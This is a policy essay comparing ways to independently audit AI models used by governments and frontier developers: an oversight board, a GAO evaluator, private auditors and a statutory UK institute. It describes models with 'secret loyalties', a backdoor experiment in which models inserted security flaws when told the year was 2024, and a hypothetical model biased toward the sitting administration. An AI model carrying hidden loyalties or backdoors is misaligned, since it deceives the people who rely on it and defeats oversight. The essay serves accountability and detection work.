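In 2024, writers from the Brennan Center proposed in Just Security that Congress expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to cover AI or create a similar board. The White House budget office had recently told agencies to manage the risks of their AI systems and notify people affected by certain decisions, but had exempted national security systems. People harmed by a secret system can rarely challenge it in court, because they usually don't know it exists. A board whose members hold security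 clearances could examine the system on their behalf, as PCLOB had done with surveillance programmes.

PCLOB may review only counterterrorism work, so it could miss an AI system that looks for foreign spies. The new board would cover all AI in national security systems, from the decision to adopt a system to changes made after it is in use. It would consider civil rights as well as privacy, and could recommend that an agency stop using a system. Each agency would have to appoint a senior official to tell the board about its existing and planned systems. These reports would spare the board a problem GAO has with the secret framework for reviewing models, which is that auditors have to know what to ask for.

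Under the proposal, all members would also work full-time. At PCLOB only the chair does, while the others are paid by the day and may work only a limited number of days a year. Most members had stayed for about three years, and only one had served a full six-year term. The board had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, or about one document a year since its first members took office in 2012. If an AI board worked at that pace, developers would release and replace several generations of a model between its reports.

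Some members of the new board would be experts in computer science and machine learning, and a committee of outside specialists would advise them. The board could pay its technical staff more than normal civil service rates. It would have an express right of access to training data, test procedures and the models themselves, which Congress considered giving PCLOB in 2021. The proposal did not include a budget, but it cited the $149 million received by the Justice Department's inspector general, about 12 times as much as PCLOB received.

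Within a year of the proposal, Trump had dismissed three of PCLOB's members and left it without a quorum. The proposal copied PCLOB's six-year terms and suggested no limit on dismissal. Congress could add a limit, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* courts would probably strike it down if the proposed board were part of the executive branch. The proposal also kept PCLOB's subpoena procedure, so the board would depend on the Attorney General to get evidence from an AI company.

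Supporters can reply that much of the design doesn't depend on members' job security. Even if the president replaced every member, agencies would still have to notify the board of their systems and hand over training data. Congress could also require the board's staff to keep a list of unanswered requests and send it to committees during a vacancy. These duties would help with ordinary faults, such as a model an agency never tested properly, because a president usually has little reason to protect such a model. They would help much less with a finding that embarrassed the president.

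### An evaluator that answers to Congress

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, is mainly concerned with embarrassing findings. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden tendency to advance one person's or organisation's interests whenever an opportunity arises. It differs from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment, for example, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the backdoor failed.

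Officials have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign government, because it would harm the executive, but they have no such reason to look for one that favours them. A president might even benefit from an intelligence model that overlooked evidence against his allies.

The executive also has great influence over the companies that build the models. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Other departments decide whether companies can export chips, whether to bring antitrust cases, and which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The Foundation for American Innovation compares this influence with the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Two lower courts thought that pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court rejected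 the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

If officials test each model against their own idea of good behaviour before deciding whether to buy it, developers can work out what officials like, and a president could get a loyal model without asking for one. The think tank therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the Government Accountability Office or in a new body outside the executive. The evaluator would test both specialised government models and the commercial ones that most offices use, report to Congress, and publish its results where possible.

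The argument about incentives is persuasive, though the think tank cites no real case of a government model with a secret loyalty. The think tank also treats the executive as more united than it is. A new administration would want to know whether its agencies' models favoured the old one, and a career official might report a suspicious result before then. But the new administration might take office years after the model began to influence decisions, and the official might have no safe way to tell Congress about a classified system.

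The think tank also claims that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models is inside the executive branch. METR and other private groups also test some of these models, but they need the developer's consent and generally can't examine a version that runs on a classified network.

Placing the evaluator in GAO would have several advantages. GAO has a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 staff, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can dismiss him. In 2025, GAO turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, saying that GAO works for Congress and is not subject to executive orders (Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course*, 2025).

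However, GAO has limited access to intelligence agencies. Under the United States Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the Director of National Intelligence writes the rules on what GAO can see. He must consult the Comptroller General but doesn't need his agreement, and he can change them at any time. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the task force responsible for keeping America ahead in AI.

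The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set rules for the Government Accountability Office's (GAO's) access to intelligence agencies' information in 2011, in *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information*. Agencies may not refuse GAO categorically and must explain each denial in writing, but the head of each agency decides what to share. Under the rules, agencies should generally withhold information that falls under the congressional intelligence committees when GAO wants it for a review of "core" intelligence work, which includes collection, analysis and analytical techniques. A model that sorts intelligence reports would almost certainly count as an analytical technique. GAO would have a better chance of examining a chatbot the same agency used to book travel.

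Agencies resisted GAO before these rules existed. McClanahan (2023), an advocate who gave written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes an earlier complaint that this resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work, including work for the intelligence committees. Congress responded by leaving the details to the executive. To make the evaluator effective, Congress would have to write the right of access into the statute, which would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

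GAO would also need new technical skills. It has a science and technology team and has published a framework for auditing agencies' AI, but it isn't known to have searched a frontier model for hidden aims. In the hidden-objective experiment at Anthropic, the successful teams had the model's weights and training data. GAO would have to get these from the developer, and would need specialists who could use them. Money is a smaller obstacle, since three per cent of GAO's budget would be about $27 million, nearly three times what CAISSI receives.

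Developers may now hesitate to cooperate. On 20 November 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of any request from Congress about their work for the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026). Lawyers quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions* point out that it is unclear whether the order covers requests from GAO.

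Most large AI developers sell to the government, so the order could reach them. On a narrow reading, a company could still hand over a model's weights, because they are not communications. But emails in which officials told the company how the model should behave might be privileged, and they could be the best evidence of where a bias came from. The order sets no deadline for officials to decide, so a company could also wait indefinitely for instructions. Congress can still issue subpoenas, but enforcing one in court can take months or years.

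The administration is also trying to choose GAO's next leader. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has said GAO "shouldn't exist" and has told agencies to treat its opinions as non-binding. Trump has nominated Vought's deputy, Eric Ueland, as Comptroller General. A Senate committee approved him 8–7 on 1 December 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*.

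By law, a commission of ten people recommends at least three candidates to the president to lead the GAO. The commission didn't do its usual review this time. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had complied with the wording of the law but was less sure it had complied with the intent. Ueland told senators that he would not be anyone's "stooge" or "lackey". But 540 former GAO employees warned that a party that sees the agency's leader as partisan will easily dismiss even strong evidence.

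Ueland's confirmation is not certain. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Senator Thom Tillis, another Republican, has kept him out of a group vote on nominees. If the Senate confirms Ueland separately before Democrats take control in January, he could stay until 2041. The long term and strong protection from removal that make GAO attractive would then apply to a former White House official. Congress would find it hard to remove him if he suppressed a finding, though his background doesn't mean he would.

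Congress could avoid this risk by creating a separate office and having the leaders of both parties choose its head jointly. The office could test models and report on them but could not block a purchase. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom only Congress can dismiss.

Some of the work could begin without a new law. Congressional offices mostly use ordinary commercial AI products, which outside researchers can already test for political bias. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that developers might welcome such tests, because a company pressed by officials to add a secret loyalty could truthfully answer that testers would probably find it. The tests wouldn't cover the versions adapted for classified work, but they would provide a comparison if Congress later got access to those versions.

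### Private auditors, some with clearances

A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, and a private firm can pay engineers more than a government office can. Brundage and colleagues also argue that using private firms would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise. Financial auditing is a precedent, since auditors see companies' secrets and publish conclusions that investors use.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company would have controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent committee of its board to make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as models that get into computer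 systems in unintended ways.

The accord is one page long and has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no rules for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. The company chooses and pays the auditor without needing the government's approval.

Officials and the companies set dates when they met on 3 December. According to Reuters, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. The companies should have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committees to meet by then. This gives the companies four weeks to hire auditors, who will start before the standards are due. An early start could be useful if the auditors help identify weak standards, but a company could choose a firm that promises to accept whatever standards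 it adopts.

The companies plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Developers know their own systems best, but an industry group has an interest in standards its members can meet.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, proposes much more detailed safeguards. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from a limited check of particular systems to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider only the lower two levels feasible so far. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a company could keep its promise with the weakest kind of audit.

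One proposal calls for standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the auditor with the gentlest terms. A lead auditor should hold no shares in the company under audit, and a public register should list other financial ties. If the company refuses to provide evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst. A similar rule would be useful in classified work, where an agency can always cite secrecy, although the auditor would need a way to tell a good reason from a bad one.

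In other industries, an auditor's independence is in doubt when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. This threshold is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees, and had no other business, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. It could reduce that share by also working for smaller companies, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

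Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They suggest letting several governments appoint its board so that no single government controls it. But if the body could punish American firms under American law, a court would probably see that as executive power, and after *Slaughter* the president would have to be able to control the body.

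State law could make audits compulsory. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. A law he signed in 2025 instead requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. A state could set strict rules on conflicts of interest and publication, and the president could not stop the audits by withdrawing from a voluntary accord. But a state can't give its auditors security clearances or order the NSA to share a threat file.

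Private firms also sell AI testing to Britain's Ministry of Defence. Their customer is the system's user, not its developer, so they have less reason to please the developer. But the ministry may not want to hear that it bought a bad model, and it decides who gets the next contract. A firm also needs a government sponsor before it can get approval to keep secret material on its premises.

Financial auditing shows the problem with letting clients pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors tended to rubber-stamp their clients' accounts before the 2008 crisis. They think insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead, but admit there is little evidence on which would work best. For example, a levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer's yearly revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for at least 33 limited audits at the price Brundage and colleagues guess.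 An independent body could then assign the auditors, so that no company chose its own.

Funding auditors through a levy would not stop the executive from revoking their engineers' clearances. Auditors could limit the damage by keeping the classified part of their work small. Most checks on a company's controls don't require classified information, and a government laboratory could run the secret tests and give the auditor the scores. The auditor would have to trust those scores and should tell readers that it is relying on them.

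### A statute for an existing institute

Another proposal is to give legal powers and protection to an institute that already tests models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government planned to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the institute now called UK AISI into an arm's-length body. Parliament has not passed such a law.

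The institute's great advantage is that it already exists. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff, and estimate that all the world's specialised groups for testing frontier AI together have only a few hundred full-time employees. A new body would have to recruit from the same pool. It could also take years to start, as PCLOB did after Congress rebuilt it in 2007.

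A strong statute would set rules for the institute as well as give it legal status, and Parliament could copy much of it from the rules for existing British bodies. The head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can dismiss him only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. A commission of MPs examines the office's budget. The head of an AI institute would probably need a shorter term because the field changes quickly, but the other rules could apply with little change.

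To give the institute access to models, Parliament could adapt the duty in the Investigatory Powers Act that requires telecommunications companies to help the commissioner. Developers above a certain size would have to give the institute each new model before release, including a version with reduced safeguards. The institute would write its own public reports, and officials would have to explain any cuts they wanted. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could receive the full version. Ministers could then no longer stop the reports with a private instruction.

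Compulsory access might make companies less cooperative. At present they can explain odd results and share unfinished models without worrying that a regulator will use the information against them. If the law required them to give access, their lawyers might stop them from sharing anything more than it required. Most frontier developers are American, so if Britain demanded too much, a company could delay releasing its model there or ask the US government to object.

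Parliament could reduce this risk by leaving decisions about release to someone else. A bad test result would then start a discussion rather than automatically ban the model. The law could set a minimum that every developer has to share, while friendlier companies continued to share more. The institute's testers would also have less reason than they do now to be gentle with companies.

Congress could pass a similar law for CAISSI. The president could probably still dismiss its director, but the law could require CAISSI to publish an unclassified result within, say, 60 days of each test. If such a law had been in force in June 2026, officials could not lawfully have halted CAISSI's reports just by telling it to pause.

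### Two cases

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to the same two invented cases. In the first, a company has built a model that can break into the control systems of power stations and plans to release it in 30 days. The reviewer needs to know how much the model would help real attackers, whether its safeguards work, and which power companies to warn.

The reviewer needs quick access to the model, a secure laboratory, and intelligence on what hostile groups can already do. The company has the strongest reason to play down the danger, since a delay would cost it money. The government would usually want an honest answer because it would have to deal with any blackouts. A government institute with a legal right to access the model suits this case best.

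The institute's independence would still matter because an intelligence agency might prefer to keep one of the model's attack methods secret for its own use when the owners of power stations need to know about it. A duty to send the full finding to legislators within a few days would make such a decision harder to hide. A private auditor could complement the institute by checking each month whether the company's safeguards still work and whether it is protecting the model's weights from theft.

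In the second case, an intelligence agency uses a model to decide which reports of misconduct by officials deserve an investigation. A reviewer invents 1,000 reports and gives the model two versions of each, which differ only in whether the accused official works for the current administration or worked for the previous one. The model recommends investigating 240 of the officials from the previous administration but only 180 from the current one.

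A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended it. The training data may contain more completed investigations of the previous administration because there has been more time to complete them. The developer may have tried to please its customer, or an agency official may have added an instruction. To tell these explanations apart, the reviewer needs the training records, the agency's instructions to the model, and the correspondence between the agency and the developer.

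This reviewer doesn't need to know anything about foreign hackers, and she can take a few months if the agency stops relying on the model in the meantime. Her independence from the president matters far more than in the first case. An institute that answers to a minister would be reviewing its own superiors, so an evaluator that answers to the legislature would be better.

| Design | Company model with dangerous cyber skills | Government model biased towards the administration |
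|---|---|---|
| Board modelled on PCLOB | Poor fit: its job is to review agencies, and it would probably be too slow | Right mandate and access, but the president could dismiss the members |
| Evaluator answering to Congress | Useful as a later check, but lacks threat intelligence and has no quick route to the model | Best incentives, but needs a new legal right to see intelligence systems |
| Private auditors | Good at checking the company's controls; weaker on secret threats | Weak: the accord doesn't mention political bias, and both the developer and the auditor's clearances depend on the executive |
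| Institute with a statute | Best fit, if it can demand the model and must report to legislators | Weak while it answers to a minister; better if it answers to Parliament |

An evaluator that works for Congress could be biased too. A majority hostile to the president might order tests until one produced an embarrassing gap, then publish only that result. Congress could guard against this by having leaders of both parties approve the questions in advance, running the same test under every administration, and releasing all the results to both parties.

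Britain could combine the two roles more easily than the United States, because Parliament can protect an institute's head from ministers and still let the institute use executive powers. But staff who had worked with GCHQ on hacking tests might be reluctant to accuse the agency of using a biased model. A separate team under the National Audit Office or the Intelligence and Security Committee could do that work.

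Two reviewers would have to compete for the same few engineers with security clearances. They could save money by sharing secure computers and testing software, as long as the legislature's team wrote its own test questions and kept its own results. The team would also need its own copy of the model, because an agency that knew about the test could correct a bias in the shared copy and leave it in the one that analysts use.
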